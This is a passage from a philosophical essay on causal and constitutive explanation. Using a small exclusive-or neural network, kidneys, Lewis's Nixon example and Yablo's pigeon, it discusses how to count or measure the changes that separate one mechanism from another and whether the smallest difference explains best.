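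AC3 would exclude this set of three, because it lets us choose new values when we test a subset. This keeps the list of irreducible sets short, but it also removes y's threshold from the explanation. Every set of parameters that can produce inclusive or contains at least one parameter that could have done so alone, and the threshold is not one of those. It still matters, because lowering it to ½ would produce inclusive or if h2's weight were −½. The degree of responsibility takes this into account by assigning the threshold 1/2, since we have to make one other change before it is decisive. If we want to know which parameters matter, it is better to test a set at the values we chose for it. Both ways of testing give one as the fewest changes needed.

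### Two kidneys

Redundant parts are common in living things, and experiments on one part at a time tend to miss them. Craver and colleagues give the example of the kidneys, which regulate the concentration of dissolved substances in the blood. Either kidney can do this alone, so an experimenter who removes one detects no change unless she puts the system under heavy strain. If she removes both, regulation fails.

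Each kidney fails the inhibition test, so matched interlevel experiments can't establish that either one is a component. Craver and colleagues don't infer that the kidneys are irrelevant. But Baumgartner and Casini quote an argument from Craver's 2007 book that excluded increased blood flow from cognitive mechanisms. The same argument would exclude each kidney in turn, although together they are indispensable.

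Counting handles the case more easily. Removing both kidneys is an irreducible set of two changes. For either kidney, k is 1, because we have to remove the other before this one becomes decisive. Each kidney therefore has responsibility 1/2. If someone has already lost one kidney, the remaining one has responsibility 1.

The result also depends on how we define the capacity, even if the kidneys stay the same. If we widen the range of conditions to include a strain so heavy that the body needs both kidneys, removing either one destroys the capacity. Each kidney then has responsibility 1, and we have two irreducible sets with one member each.

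Degrees of responsibility don't measure how much work a part does. If one kidney did nine tenths of the filtering but either could manage alone, they would still have equal responsibility. Chockler and colleagues note that the measure can also help engineers assess how well a system would survive failures. A part with responsibility 1 is a single point of failure. An engineer might therefore insist that no part have a responsibility above 1/3, so that every part has at least two backups. A responsibility of 1/100 may indicate unnecessary duplication.

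Craver and colleagues suggest a different approach to redundancy, which Couch and Jens Harbecke developed from Mackie's theory of causation. It defines a component as a necessary part of some collection of parts that is sufficient for the phenomenon. The left kidney and the rest of the system form one such collection, and the right kidney and the rest form another, so both kidneys count as components. This approach fits well with counting interventions. We can use it to identify which parts belong to the mechanism, then count how many must fail together to remove a capacity. Removing the capacity requires breaking every sufficient collection, and removing both kidneys is one way to do that without unnecessary changes.

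### How many experiments discovery takes

An experimenter who doesn't know about the second kidney may need many experiments to discover that removing both matters. The number of experiments needed is different from the number of changes that separate two mechanisms. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) works out how many experiments researchers need to discover which variables directly affect which others.

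If each experiment can randomise only one variable, researchers need up to N − 1 experiments for N variables. If they can randomise any number at once, independently of each other, they need at most log₂(N) + 1, rounded down. For eight variables, the maximum falls from seven experiments to four, and for 1,024 variables it falls from 1,023 to 11.

Researchers need fewer experiments if each one tests many pairs of variables at once. To find out whether A affects B, they can randomise A, leave B alone and see whether B varies with A. If they randomise both, they learn nothing about the connection between the two. With eight variables, A to H, they could randomise A, B, C and D in one experiment, then A, B, E and F, then A, C, E and G. For any two variables, at least one of these experiments randomises one and leaves the other alone. But all three randomise A, which breaks any influence the other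 variables have on it, so the researchers also need a fourth experiment in which they observe all eight variables without interfering.

These results assume that the system has no feedback, that no unmeasured variable affects two of the measured ones, and that sample selection does not bias the data. They also assume that variables are statistically independent only when the causal structure makes them so. The exclusive-or network violates this assumption when its inputs are fair coin tosses. Whatever x1 is, y has an even chance of firing, so x1 and y are independent even though x1 affects y through both hidden units.

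The bounds have to hold for even the most difficult causal structure. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) instead examines how well researchers would typically do if they intervened on single variables chosen at random. For one kind of sparse random network, it proves that the proportion of causal links whose direction they fail to recover varies less around its average as the network grows.

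Neither kind of result measures how far one mechanism is from another. An experiment that randomises four variables still counts as one experiment. Researchers who discovered that h2 affects y would not know that its weight was −1, so they couldn't say which change to that weight would give the network a different capacity. An engineer who already knows every weight and threshold needs no experiments, but the network is still two parameter changes away from one that computes "and".

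Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from uncertainty in a similar way. They define an agent's degree of blame as the average responsibility of her action over the situations she considers possible. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler 2016) repeats an example in which ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows who. That marksman has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If we didn't know which of ten units silenced y, we could likewise average each unit's responsibility over the possibilities. The average would depend on our uncertainty as well as on the network.

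### When several changes tie

Several sets of changes can tie for the smallest. In the 11–0 vote, any of the 462 possible groups of six voters could have changed the result by switching together. Naming one of these groups to explain the victory would be arbitrary. A better explanation is that B had five more votes than he needed, which covers all 462 groups.

The exclusive-or network has a tie of a different kind when the foil is inclusive or. Changing any one of five parameters is enough:

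| Parameter | Change | What happens when both inputs are on |
|---|---|---|
| h2's weight in the rule for y | −1 to 0 | h2 fires but doesn't affect y |
| h2's threshold | 2 to 3 | h2 stays silent |
| h2's weight on x1 | 1 to 0 | h2 stays silent |
| h2's weight on x2 | 1 to 0 | h2 stays silent |
| h1's weight in the rule for y | 1 to 2 | h2 fires but no longer keeps y silent |

Changing any one of the other four parameters alone would not work. If we change only h1's threshold or one of its input weights, h2 still keeps y from firing when both inputs are on. Changing only y's threshold doesn't help either, because the sum at y is 0 both when no input is on and when both are, so y would fire in both cases or in neither.

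The explanation should join these five features with "and", because the network actually has all of them. It computes exclusive or because h2's weight is −1 and its threshold is 2, and so on. The word "or" belongs in the description of the alternatives, since the network would have computed inclusive or if any one of the features had been suitably different.

Halpern's forest fires help show why this tie differs from the one in the election. If the fire needs both the lightning and the match, every version of the definition counts each as a cause by itself. If either is enough to start the fire, his 2015 version counts only the two together as a cause. The five parameters are like the fire that needs both, because the capacity depends on each of them separately. The voters at 11–0 and the two kidneys are like the fire that needs only one, because changing just one voter or one kidney makes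 no difference.

We could also pick one of the five changes, and sometimes we have good reason to, such as a second output that depends on h2 or a technician who can adjust only some of the parameters. Halpern mentions another possible reason, which is that we should disregard imagined situations less normal than the actual one. He and Christopher Hitchcock developed this idea for actual causes. It could help with organs, which have a normal way of working, but it is hard to see why a weight of 0 would be more or less normal than a threshold of 3.

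Whether citing one change is enough depends on the question. If someone asks for a smallest change that would turn exclusive or into inclusive or, any of the five is a complete answer. If she asks what makes the network compute exclusive rather than inclusive or, an answer that cites only h2's weight is true but incomplete, since she might conclude that h2's threshold doesn't matter. We can avoid this by describing what the five changes have in common. When both inputs are on, h2 fires, and its negative signal cancels enough of h1's signal to keep y below its threshold. Each change in the table prevents this. The description doesn't tell an engineer which parameter to adjust. She might prefer the one that has to move least, provided she can compare a change in a weight with a change in a threshold.

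## Measuring how similar two mechanisms are

Counting the changes treats them all alike, however large. A baker who leaves the yeast out of a loaf makes only one change, but her loaf is far less like the usual one than if she had made three changes by using a gram less each of flour, salt and water.

The rule for y in the exclusive-or network gives us a numerical version. Moving h2's weight from −1 to 0 makes the network compute inclusive or. So does moving all three of y's numbers by a third, so that h1's weight is 1⅓, h2's weight is −⅔ and the threshold is ⅔. With both inputs on, the sum at y is then ⅔, which just reaches the threshold. Which alternative is closer depends on how we measure:

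| Measure | Moving h2's weight by 1 | Moving three numbers by ⅓ each |
|---|---|---|
| How many numbers change | 1 | 3 |
| Total movement | 1 | 1 |
| Straight-line distance | 1 | 0.58 |
| Largest single movement | 1 | 0.33 |

The straight-line distance is the square root of the sum of the squared movements. Changing h2's weight alone is the smaller difference by the count, the two options tie by the total, and the three slight changes are smaller by the other two measures. To choose between these measures, we need some idea of what makes one mechanism similar to another.

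### Lewis's ordering of possible worlds

Philosophers have argued about similarity mostly in connection with counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis (1979) evaluates them by comparing possible worlds, or complete ways things might have been. On his analysis, "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true if some world with both A and C is more similar overall to the actual world than any world with A but without C.

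Kit Fine objected that Lewis's analysis gives the wrong answer for "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust." Suppose the statement is true and no holocaust ever occurs. A world in which Nixon presses the button and a small fault stops the missiles seems much more like ours than a world in ruins. So the analysis seems to imply that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been no holocaust.

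Lewis replies that the similarity we judge offhand need not be the similarity that governs counterfactuals. He infers which similarity does govern them from counterfactuals we already accept. He imagines a world with deterministic laws in which the launch system works perfectly and Nixon never presses the button, and compares it with worlds in which Nixon does press it. A "miracle" here is an event that breaks the laws of the original world but not those of the world in which it happens.

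- **One small miracle.** History is the same until shortly before the press, when a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain. He presses the button, everything then follows the original laws, and the holocaust takes place.
- **No miracle.** The original laws hold throughout. But two worlds with the same deterministic laws are alike always or never, so this world differs from the original through its entire past.
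- **Two small miracles.** Nixon presses the button, and a second small miracle stops the signal on its way to the rockets. The two worlds stay roughly alike, but this one has his fingerprints on the button and the click on a tape.
- **A huge miracle.** After the press, a miracle stops the signal and removes every trace of what Nixon did, including his memories and the light that has already left through the window. From then on, this world matches the original exactly.

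If Fine's counterfactual is true, the world with one small miracle has to be the closest. Lewis gets this result with four priorities, in order of importance:

1. Avoid big, varied violations of law that affect many places.
2. Make the region of exact match as large as possible.
3. Avoid small, local violations too.
4. Give approximate similarity little or no weight.

The world with the huge miracle violates the first priority, and the world without miracles does badly on the second because it does not match the original anywhere. The world with two small miracles does badly on the third because the extra miracle produces only an approximate match.

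Counting still matters in this ordering. Lewis explains that a big miracle consists of many little ones, because removing a fingerprint and removing a sound from a tape require different violations of the laws of nature in different places.

Lewis's ordering of priorities is meant to explain why later events depend on earlier ones and not the reverse. A small miracle can make two worlds diverge, but Lewis thinks that only a huge one could make them match again. In *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, Elga argues that the analysis fails to produce this asymmetry in many ordinary cases involving thermodynamically irreversible processes. If he is right, the priorities fail even for some of the counterfactuals Lewis designed them to handle.

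We can adapt Lewis's priorities to mechanisms, though he did not develop them for that purpose. Changing only h2's weight leaves eight of the network's nine parameters unchanged, while changing three parameters by a third each leaves only six unchanged. If exact match matters much more than approximate match, the single change is smaller. This is a reason to count changes before considering their size.

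Lewis's method is harder to adapt. He could test a similarity ordering against counterfactuals that almost everyone accepts, such as the one about the button. Few people have firm opinions about which parameter would have been different if the network had computed inclusive or, so we have much less to test an ordering against.

### Holding the rest fixed

Pearl and Woodward can handle the button example without ranking worlds. We set the variable for the button to "pressed" and leave the other equations alone. The signal reaches the rockets, and the holocaust follows. To prevent it, we would have to change another equation, and the counterfactual doesn't include that change. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, point out that Lewis's small miracles would count as interventions.

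The two approaches are compatible. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) draws on Halpern's result that causal models correspond to a subset of Lewis-style structures. But Lewis's framework also allows backtracking, which means inferring that the past would have been different if the present had been different. Setting a variable in a causal model never changes anything upstream of it.

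Eric Hiddleston's theory combines a causal model with a requirement of minimal change. Vandenburgh's *Causal Models and the Logic of Counterfactuals* explains the theory with the example of a ceremonial cannon. Lighting the fuse has a 95% chance of causing an explosion, and an explosion always causes a flash and a bang. Someone lights the fuse and the cannon explodes. What would have happened if there had been no flash?

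Pearl's method removes the flash and leaves the explosion alone, so there is still a bang. Hiddleston keeps the causal laws intact, so without a flash there is no explosion, and therefore no bang. Either nobody lit the fuse, or the lit fuse failed to set off the charge, which happens 5% of the time. Hiddleston selects the break that is "as minor and as late as is lawfully possible", so someone still lit the fuse, but it failed to set off the charge.

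Vandenburgh objects that Hiddleston's theory has trouble with simpler counterfactuals. Suppose nobody lit the fuse. We might say that lighting it would have caused an explosion, but this is false on Hiddleston's theory because of the 5% chance of failure. Vandenburgh represents that chance by a separate variable, which is on if something inhibits the explosion. The statement is then true whenever that variable is off.

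*Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow 2022) groups Hiddleston's theory with Pearl's and Woodward's as theories of causal counterfactuals. Such theories generally hold fixed whatever the antecedent does not causally influence. From this rule, we can work out what to hold fixed once we know what to change. But when we ask how a network might have computed inclusive *or*, we don't yet know what to change, and changing any one of five parameters would be enough.

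Hiddleston's preference for late breaks can narrow the choice if we apply it to the network, which neither he nor Vandenburgh discusses. We treat each parameter as a variable set outside the model. Raising h2's threshold to 3, or lowering one of its input weights, changes h2's output when both inputs are on. Changing a weight in the rule for y does not affect h1 or h2. Under Vandenburgh's formal version of Hiddleston's requirement, these later changes are preferable, so two of the five remain: setting h2's weight to 0 or raising h1's weight to 2.

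This preference probably doesn't belong in a constitutive explanation. It makes sense to disturb as little of the past as possible when we imagine a different event. But all nine parameters are in place at the same time, and being closer to the output doesn't make a parameter any less responsible for the capacity.

Minimal change also need not give a complete ranking. In an example that Vandenburgh traces to John Pollock and Hiddleston, three switches control two lights. The left light comes on if switch 1 or 2 is on, and the right light comes on if switch 2 or 3 is on. All the switches are currently off. To turn on both lights, we could flip switch 2, or flip switches 1 and 3. Neither method includes an unnecessary flip, so Vandenburgh counts both as minimal.

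Lewis's logic requires us to rank two ways of turning on both lights, flipping switch 2 alone and flipping switches 1 and 3 together. The minimal ways of turning on the right light are to flip switch 2 or to flip switch 3, and switch 1 stays off in both. Flipping switch 2 also turns on the left light. In Lewis's logic, it follows that if both lights were on, switch 1 would still be off, so flipping switch 2 must be a smaller change than flipping switches 1 and 3. On Vandenburgh's account this doesn't follow, because switches 1 and 3 might be on instead.

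Counting agrees with Lewis's logic here, since one flip is fewer than two. According to *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022), a theory by Fisher also counts, but only when no backtracking solution exists, in which case it minimizes the number of interventions. Otherwise it applies Hiddleston's condition.

### Ranking alternatives by normality

We could also prefer alternatives that are more normal. Halpern and Hitchcock rank the situations a causal model can describe by how normal they are. "Normal" can mean statistically common, or in line with a moral rule, a law, a policy or the way a machine is supposed to work. One situation is more normal than another if some variables have more typical values in it and none has a less typical value. If each is more typical in some respects, we usually can't compare them.

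Halpern and Hitchcock use this ranking to revise the Halpern–Pearl definition of a cause. They require a witness, the imagined situation in which changing the cause prevents the outcome, to be at least as normal as what actually happened. They then grade each cause by its most normal witness. Causation therefore comes in degrees, as it does with the degree of responsibility, but the grade isn't based on the number of changes.

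An experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser illustrates the idea. A receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has nothing to write with. Participants rated statements about who caused the problem from −3 (completely disagree) to 3 (completely agree). "Professor Smith caused the problem" averaged 2.2, and the same statement about the assistant averaged −1.2.

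In the causal model, the professor and the assistant are in the same position, because the problem would not have occurred if either had left the pen alone. But the witnesses differ:

- **For Professor Smith:** the assistant takes a pen and the professor doesn't, which is what the policy calls for.
- **For the assistant:** the professor takes a pen and the assistant doesn't, which still breaks the policy.

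The professor has the more normal witness, so he is the better cause. When the story allows both groups to take pens, people rate the two causes more similarly, as the account predicts.

One objection is that causation should be objective, whereas many norms depend on people's values and institutions. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the equations of a causal model are objective once someone has chosen suitable variables. We use norms only when we attribute an outcome to a particular cause, often because we want to know who is responsible or what to correct.

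This reply is convincing for missing pens, but it limits what normality can do for constitutive explanation. Which parameters give a network its capacity depends on its equations, which Halpern and Hitchcock treat as objective. They also say that their normality ranking does not determine which worlds are closer for evaluating counterfactuals. Normality can therefore help us decide which alternatives are worth mentioning, but it doesn't measure how far they are from the actual mechanism. The matching condition on experiments is similarly limited because it excludes unusual levels of stimulation without ranking the rest.

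### Putting a price on each change

We could instead measure the distance between two mechanisms directly, by giving each parameter a price per unit of movement. If parameter i moves by dᵢ and its price is pᵢ, then for the nine parameters of the exclusive-or network:

cost = p₁|d₁| + p₂|d₂| + … + p₉|d₉|

The bars denote absolute value, so an increase counts the same as a decrease of the same size. A parameter that is hard to change, or that we think matters more, can have a larger weight. For now, we set every weight to 1.

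When the foil is inclusive or, setting h2's weight in the rule for y to 0 changes that weight by 1. No smaller change to the weight would work, because the sum at y with both inputs on has to rise from 0 to 1. Raising h2's threshold requires a much smaller change, because any value above 2 is enough. For example, raising it from 2 to 2.1 is a change of only 0.1.

The network seems to come closest to computing inclusive or at h2's threshold, but only because we set that threshold to 2. Any threshold above 1 and up to 2 makes h2 fire on exactly the same inputs. Raising the threshold from 2 to 2.1 silences h2, but if we had chosen 1.1, we would have had to raise it by more than 0.9. The two versions of the network behave identically, unit by unit, yet the one with the lower threshold looks much farther from inclusive or.

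The weight has a similar problem. Suppose we multiply both of y's weights and its threshold by ten. Its rule is now "fire if 10h1 − 10h2 ≥ 10", and y fires on the same inputs as before. But to make the network compute inclusive or, we now have to move h2's weight from −10 to 0, a change of 10 instead of 1.

Rescaling can also reverse a ranking:

| How we write y's rule | Cost of setting h2's weight to 0 | Cost of raising h2's threshold to 3 |
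|---|---|---|
| Numbers divided by ten | 0.1 | 1 |
| Original numbers | 1 | 1 |
| Numbers multiplied by ten | 10 | 1 |

Distance in parameters therefore depends partly on how we write a mechanism down, even when every version behaves the same way. Lewis warns that some respects of comparison may count for nothing, and his example is the ratio of vowels to consonants in the writings of Wittgenstein and Heidegger. The scale used for y seems to be another such respect.

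Measuring changes as percentages solves the rescaling problem, because going from −10 to 0 and going from −1 to 0 are both changes of 100%. It doesn't solve the threshold problem, because 1.1 and 2 are still different starting points for the same behaviour. Percentage change is also undefined for a weight that starts at 0. The distance from exclusive or to inclusive or would therefore be 100%, but the distance back would be undefined.

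Taking the shortest distance between any rescaled versions of the two networks doesn't work either. If we divide y's numbers by a thousand in both networks, the two weights on h2 differ by only 0.001, and dividing further brings the distance ever closer to zero. Every pair of networks that differ only in y's numbers would therefore count as equally close.

It is better to use something outside the equations to decide how much each change counts toward the distance between two mechanisms. If we multiply a unit's weights by ten, we can count a change of a given size in them one-tenth as much, and the distance stays the same. We then have to justify how much each change counts. An engineer might use the time or energy that each adjustment takes. That gives her a meaningful distance, but someone with different tools could reasonably get a different one.

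Sometimes the scale is a real feature of the system. Suppose a stray signal of 1 reaches y while both inputs are on. In the original network, the sum at y rises from 0 to 1 and y fires by mistake. In the version with numbers ten times larger, the sum also rises to 1, but the threshold is 10, so y does not fire. If the capacity we want to explain includes working properly despite such disturbances, the two versions have different capacities, and separating them is no longer a fault in our measure.

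### Parts, organisation and behaviour

So far we have measured distance by the numbers in a mechanism's rules. We could also compare the parts it contains or what it does. To see how these can disagree, consider three changes to the exclusive-or network:

- **Disconnect h2 from y.** We set h2's weight in the rule for y to 0, and the network computes inclusive or.
- **Give the hidden units new jobs.** We make h1 fire only when x1 alone is on, make h2 fire only when x2 alone is on, and let either make y fire. This requires changing three numbers in the rules for h1 and h2 and one in the rule for y. The network still computes exclusive or.
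- **Add a spare unit.** We put in a third hidden unit and connect it to nothing. The network still computes exclusive or.

| Change | Units added or removed | Weights and thresholds changed | Input pairs with a different output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect h2 from y | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Give the hidden units new jobs | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Add a spare unit | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the three changes is the largest by a different measure, so which network is most like the original depends on whether we compare their parts, organisation or behaviour.

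A constitutive explanation needs all three distances, but for different purposes. We use behaviour to check whether we have reached the foil, and then look for a small difference in the parts and organisation. Adding the three distances together would be a mistake, because the change in behaviour is what we are trying to explain, and including it in the total would favour alternatives that change the behaviour less than the foil requires. The spare unit shows that a distance between parts can also include differences that are irrelevant to the capacity.

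Each measure involves further choices. To compare parts, we have to decide which part of one system corresponds to which part of the other. Swapping the names "h1" and "h2" in the exclusive-or network changes nothing about the network itself, but if we then compare the two versions name by name, four numbers differ: the thresholds of the two hidden units and their weights in the rule for y.

Whether two mechanisms have the same organisation depends on how much detail we include. A causal graph has an arrow wherever one variable depends directly on another, so it is the same for a forest fire that needs both lightning and a match as for one that needs just one of them. As Halpern and Hitchcock point out, the graph doesn't show *how* the fire depends on the lightning and the match. The two cases have the same organisation if we compare only the arrows, but when there is lightning without a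 match, or a match without lightning, the fire occurs only in the second case.

Two systems with matching equations can turn out to have different structures when we add detail. In another of Halpern and Hitchcock's examples, a victim survives if an assassin withholds the poison or a bodyguard adds an antidote. The equation has the same form as the one for a fire that needs only lightning or a match. But if we add a variable for whether the antidote neutralises any poison, which happens only if the drink contains poison, the two systems no longer have the same structure.

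Measuring behaviour is easier in a network this small, but we still have to decide how much weight to give each input pair. Exclusive or and inclusive or differ on only one of the four pairs, the one where both inputs are on. If both inputs are on 99% of the time, the two networks will almost always give different outputs. If they are rarely on together, someone could use one network for years without noticing that it wasn't the other.

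### The nearest input with a different output

Researchers who try to explain the decisions of machine learning systems often look for a small change to the input, rather than to the system, that would change the decision. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (White and Garcez, 2021) gives the example of Mr Jones, a 45-year-old graduate who earns $32,000. A bank's system rejects his loan application, but would have accepted it if he had earned $35,000 and everything else had been the same.

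Many methods find such an input by minimising a cost. If x is the actual input, m is the system and δ is the change to the input, they solve:

minimise cost(δ; x), provided that class(m(x + δ)) ≠ class(m(x))

Under this condition, the changed input must get a different decision. Researchers can add limits to keep the new input plausible and exclude changes nobody could make, such as becoming younger. They often measure the overall change by adding up the sizes of the individual changes or by taking the straight-line distance, so they too have to decide how a thousand dollars compares with a year of education.

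White and Garcez argue that the nearest such input explains little by itself. Mr Jones's salary might have no effect on the bank's decision until it reaches exactly $35,000. Or $34,000 might be enough if he also enrolled on an MBA. We can't tell from the single example which factors matter most, how the decision depends on each, or how they interact. They follow Woodward in thinking that a satisfactory explanation also needs a causal equation that is at least approximately true and lets us work out many such examples.

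The exclusive-or network illustrates their point. When both inputs are on, y doesn't fire, and the nearest inputs that make it fire are the two with just one input on. The same is true of a network where y fires unless both inputs are on. The two networks differ only when both inputs are off, so someone who looked only at the nearest alternatives to "both on" couldn't tell them apart.

White and Garcez report an argument by Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera that the nearest input may not be good advice, because changing one thing about a person may change others. Karimi and colleagues would instead look for the least demanding set of actions that would get the person the desired decision, treating each action as an intervention in a causal model of the person's circumstances. They admit that we rarely know the true model.

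White and Garcez's method, CLEAR, provides both an equation and examples. In one example, a neural network gave a person a 26% probability of earning more than $50,000. When CLEAR changed the person's marital status to married, the network gave 57%. CLEAR's equation predicted 61%, so users can see that the equation is off by four percentage points.

The equation improves on a single example because we can use it to predict what many other changes would do. But it is what Craver and Kaplan call a phenomenal model. It leaves out the units and weights between the inputs and the output, so even a perfect equation wouldn't show what gives the network its capacity.

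## Whether the smallest difference explains best

Even if we agreed on how to measure the distance between two mechanisms, we would need a separate argument that the smallest difference gives the best explanation. Mr Jones could learn the salary closest to his own that would have got him the loan and still know very little about how the bank's system works. We might learn just as little about a mechanism from its nearest alternative.

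### What minimality gets right

Suppose we turn exclusive or into inclusive or by setting h2's weight in the rule for y to 0 and also doubling h1's weight on x1. The second change doesn't affect the output, because h1 still fires on the same inputs. Citing both changes would repeat the mistake of explaining a man's failure to get pregnant by his taking birth control pills. Minimality excludes the change to h1 because changing h2's weight is enough on its own.

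A minimal difference also answers the question asked. If someone asks why the network computes exclusive rather than inclusive or, she isn't asking what the two capacities have in common. A list of all nine weights and thresholds contains the answer, but she would have to find it herself. And a minimal difference gives an engineer something to alter. This is close to the purpose interventionists give to explanation in general, which *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem* (Blanchard 2020) describes as identifying interventions that would have changed whatever we are explaining.

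These are all reasons not to include too much. They don't show that the smallest difference includes enough.

### Deep and fragile explanations

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, judge explanations by a different standard. An explanation, on their view, relies on a generalisation that links what we cite to what we want to explain. The explanation is deeper if the generalisation would continue to hold under a wider range of changes. They illustrate this with a formula for the height of a plant:

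height = a × water + b × fertiliser + error

A gardener can use the formula to work out how much taller the plant would have grown with more water, so it explains something. But it gives the wrong answer if she adds all the extra water on the last day of the growing season. A formula with a separate term for each week's water would hold under more ways of watering, and a theory of the plant's physiology would presumably hold under even more.

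They argue that explaining something means showing what it depends on. Galileo's law relates the height of an object's fall to the time it takes, but it fails on Mars and for falls from very great heights. Newton's laws still work in those cases because they include the planet's mass and radius. The time of the fall depends on these even where Galileo's law works, but his law leaves them out.

Hitchcock and Woodward care about a kind of generality that concerns how the same system would have behaved if its own properties had been different. We need this kind when we compare a mechanism with its alternatives. Holding true when the price of tea in China changes doesn't make a generalisation explanatory, since every true generalisation does that. Covering more kinds of system doesn't help either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if we join Galileo's law to Boyle's law,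 the combined law has more instances, but we learn nothing more about what the pressure of a gas depends on.

By this standard, the smallest difference can be a poor explanation. If we measure differences by how much the numbers change, we can turn exclusive or into inclusive or with a tiny change, raising h2's threshold from 2 to 2.01. But this works only if the inputs have a strength of almost exactly 1. If both are 1.01, their sum is 2.02, so h2 fires again and the network goes back to computing exclusive or. Setting h2's weight to 0 is a change a hundred times as large, but it works just as well with the stronger inputs.

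Even the explanation that cites h2's weight takes something for granted. With the rest of the network as it is, any negative weight gives exclusive or and any other weight gives inclusive or. But if h1's weight in the rule for y had been 1½ instead of 1, a weight of −½ on h2 would have given inclusive or. We can make this dependence explicit. Let w1 and w2 be the weights of h1 and h2 in the rule for y, and let t be its threshold. As long as the hidden units work as they do now, and t is positive and no greater than w1, the network computes:

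- exclusive or, if w1 + w2 < t
- inclusive or, if w1 + w2 ≥ t

Hitchcock and Woodward don't discuss networks, but by their standard these inequalities explain more than the claim about h2's weight, roughly as Newton's laws explain more than Galileo's. We can also use the inequalities to find minimal differences, such as raising either weight by 1, but we couldn't derive the inequalities from one minimal difference.

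Hitchcock and Woodward also consider a doctored version of Galileo's law that gives the right answer at a few chosen heights and the wrong one everywhere in between. They deny that it explains anything, and suggest that an explanatory relation should hold throughout some neighbourhood of the actual values. When we compare a weight of −1 with a weight of 0, we claim nothing false about the weights in between, but we also learn nothing about them. But Hitchcock and Woodward admit that a deeper theory of plant growth might predict this plant's height less accurately than the gardener's formula does.

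### The pigeon that pecks at red

Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck only at red things, and it pecks at a scarlet target. The target's being red seems to explain this better than its being scarlet, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson one. Woodward, who takes the example from Stephen Yablo, calls this virtue proportionality. A proportional explanation covers the conditions under which the effect would have been different and leaves out distinctions in the cause that don't affect it.

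The smallest difference isn't necessarily proportional to what it explains, because it can be too specific. Saying that h2's weight is −1 rather than 0 is like saying that the target was scarlet rather than blue, when any red would have had the same effect. A weight of −½ or −7 would have given the network the same capacity, so the proportional explanation is that the weight is negative.

Franklin-Hall argues that proportionality can't pick out "red" either. She compares three explanations of the peck:

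| Explanation | What happened | The alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Scarlet | The target was scarlet | The target was cyan |
| Red | The target was red | The target was some other colour |
| Catch-all | The pigeon saw a red target, or got food, or felt a tickle on its chin, or received an electric current in its cerebellum | None of these |

Woodward's definition requires the states of the cause to match the states of the effect. The scarlet explanation meets this requirement, because scarlet goes with pecking and cyan goes with not pecking. To prefer "red", we have to add that a good explanation covers the full range of conditions under which the pigeon would or wouldn't peck. But by that standard the catch-all explanation is better still, since we can assume that this pigeon would also have pecked if someone had fed or tickled it. Scientists don't explain things this way. An ecologist who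 attributes a shortage of rabbits to last year's boom in foxes doesn't add "or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake".

We might exclude the catch-all by requiring stability, so that an explanation depends on as few background conditions as possible. A red target makes the pigeon peck only if there is enough light, and each of the other causes needs its own conditions, so the catch-all depends on the most conditions. Franklin-Hall responds by writing the conditions into the variable, which becomes "a red target in enough light, or food in a well-aired room, and so on". The new variable covers every case and depends on no background conditions, yet we learn very little from it about what made this pigeon peck. She thinks the underlying problem is that interventionists accept anything with two possible values as a variable. They could require variables to stand for natural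 properties, or follow John Campbell and prefer variables that people can actually manipulate.

Blanchard thinks that interventionists can already account for why the red explanation is better than both the scarlet one and the catch-all. The red explanation contains everything useful in the scarlet one, because turning the target cyan is one way of making it not red, and the red explanation covers the other colours as well. But the catch-all doesn't contain everything useful in the red explanation. We learn from it that the pigeon wouldn't have pecked if nobody had shown it red, fed it or tickled it. We don't learn that changing the colour alone would have prevented the pecking, because the catch-all is compatible with the pigeon having pecked because of a tickle.

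Blanchard therefore gives an explanation credit for covering more conditions only if they are alternatives to the ones it already cites. A target can't be both scarlet and crimson all over, but a pigeon can see a red target while someone tickles it. He adds a principle of specificity, which counts against an explanation for suggesting interventions that wouldn't have worked. Preventing a tickle would have changed nothing, since nobody was tickling the pigeon. He also reports Woodward's own reply that it is better to have separate variables for colour, food and tickling. We can then see that a blindfold would block one route to pecking and leave the others open.

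Blanchard's reply works for the pigeon, and specificity seems to exclude Franklin-Hall's longest variable for the same reason. However, he limits his argument to the causes of single events, and applying it to capacities creates a problem. Suppose we treat the network's whole set of weights and thresholds as one variable. Its values exclude one another, as shades of a colour do, because a network can't have two sets of weights at once. Blanchard's rule then favours grouping together every set that gives exclusive or, including those in which the hidden units do quite different jobs. We would be saying that the network computes exclusive or because it has one of the mechanisms that compute it. Molière mocked this kind of explanation through a doctor who says that opium puts people to sleep because of its "dormitive virtue".

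Interventionists usually exclude empty explanations by requiring a cause to be logically independent of its effect, but a capacity is never logically independent of its basis. It is better to keep a separate variable for each weight and threshold. We can then replace "−1" with "negative" without bringing in other mechanisms. So the right level of detail depends on what we count as one change, and Woodward's criteria for variables seem to settle that only relative to a purpose. Siegel and Craver, in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, regard it as an open question whether ideas such as proportionality, developed for causes, also apply to constitution.

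### Taking detail away

Michael Strevens finds the right level of detail by starting with too much and removing the excess. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his explanation of why a window broke begins with all the physical influences on the event, including those that affected only the pattern of the cracks. Together they entail that the window broke, through a derivation that follows the causal process. Strevens then removes every premise that the derivation doesn't need, or replaces it with a weaker one. Whatever remains made a difference to whether the window broke.

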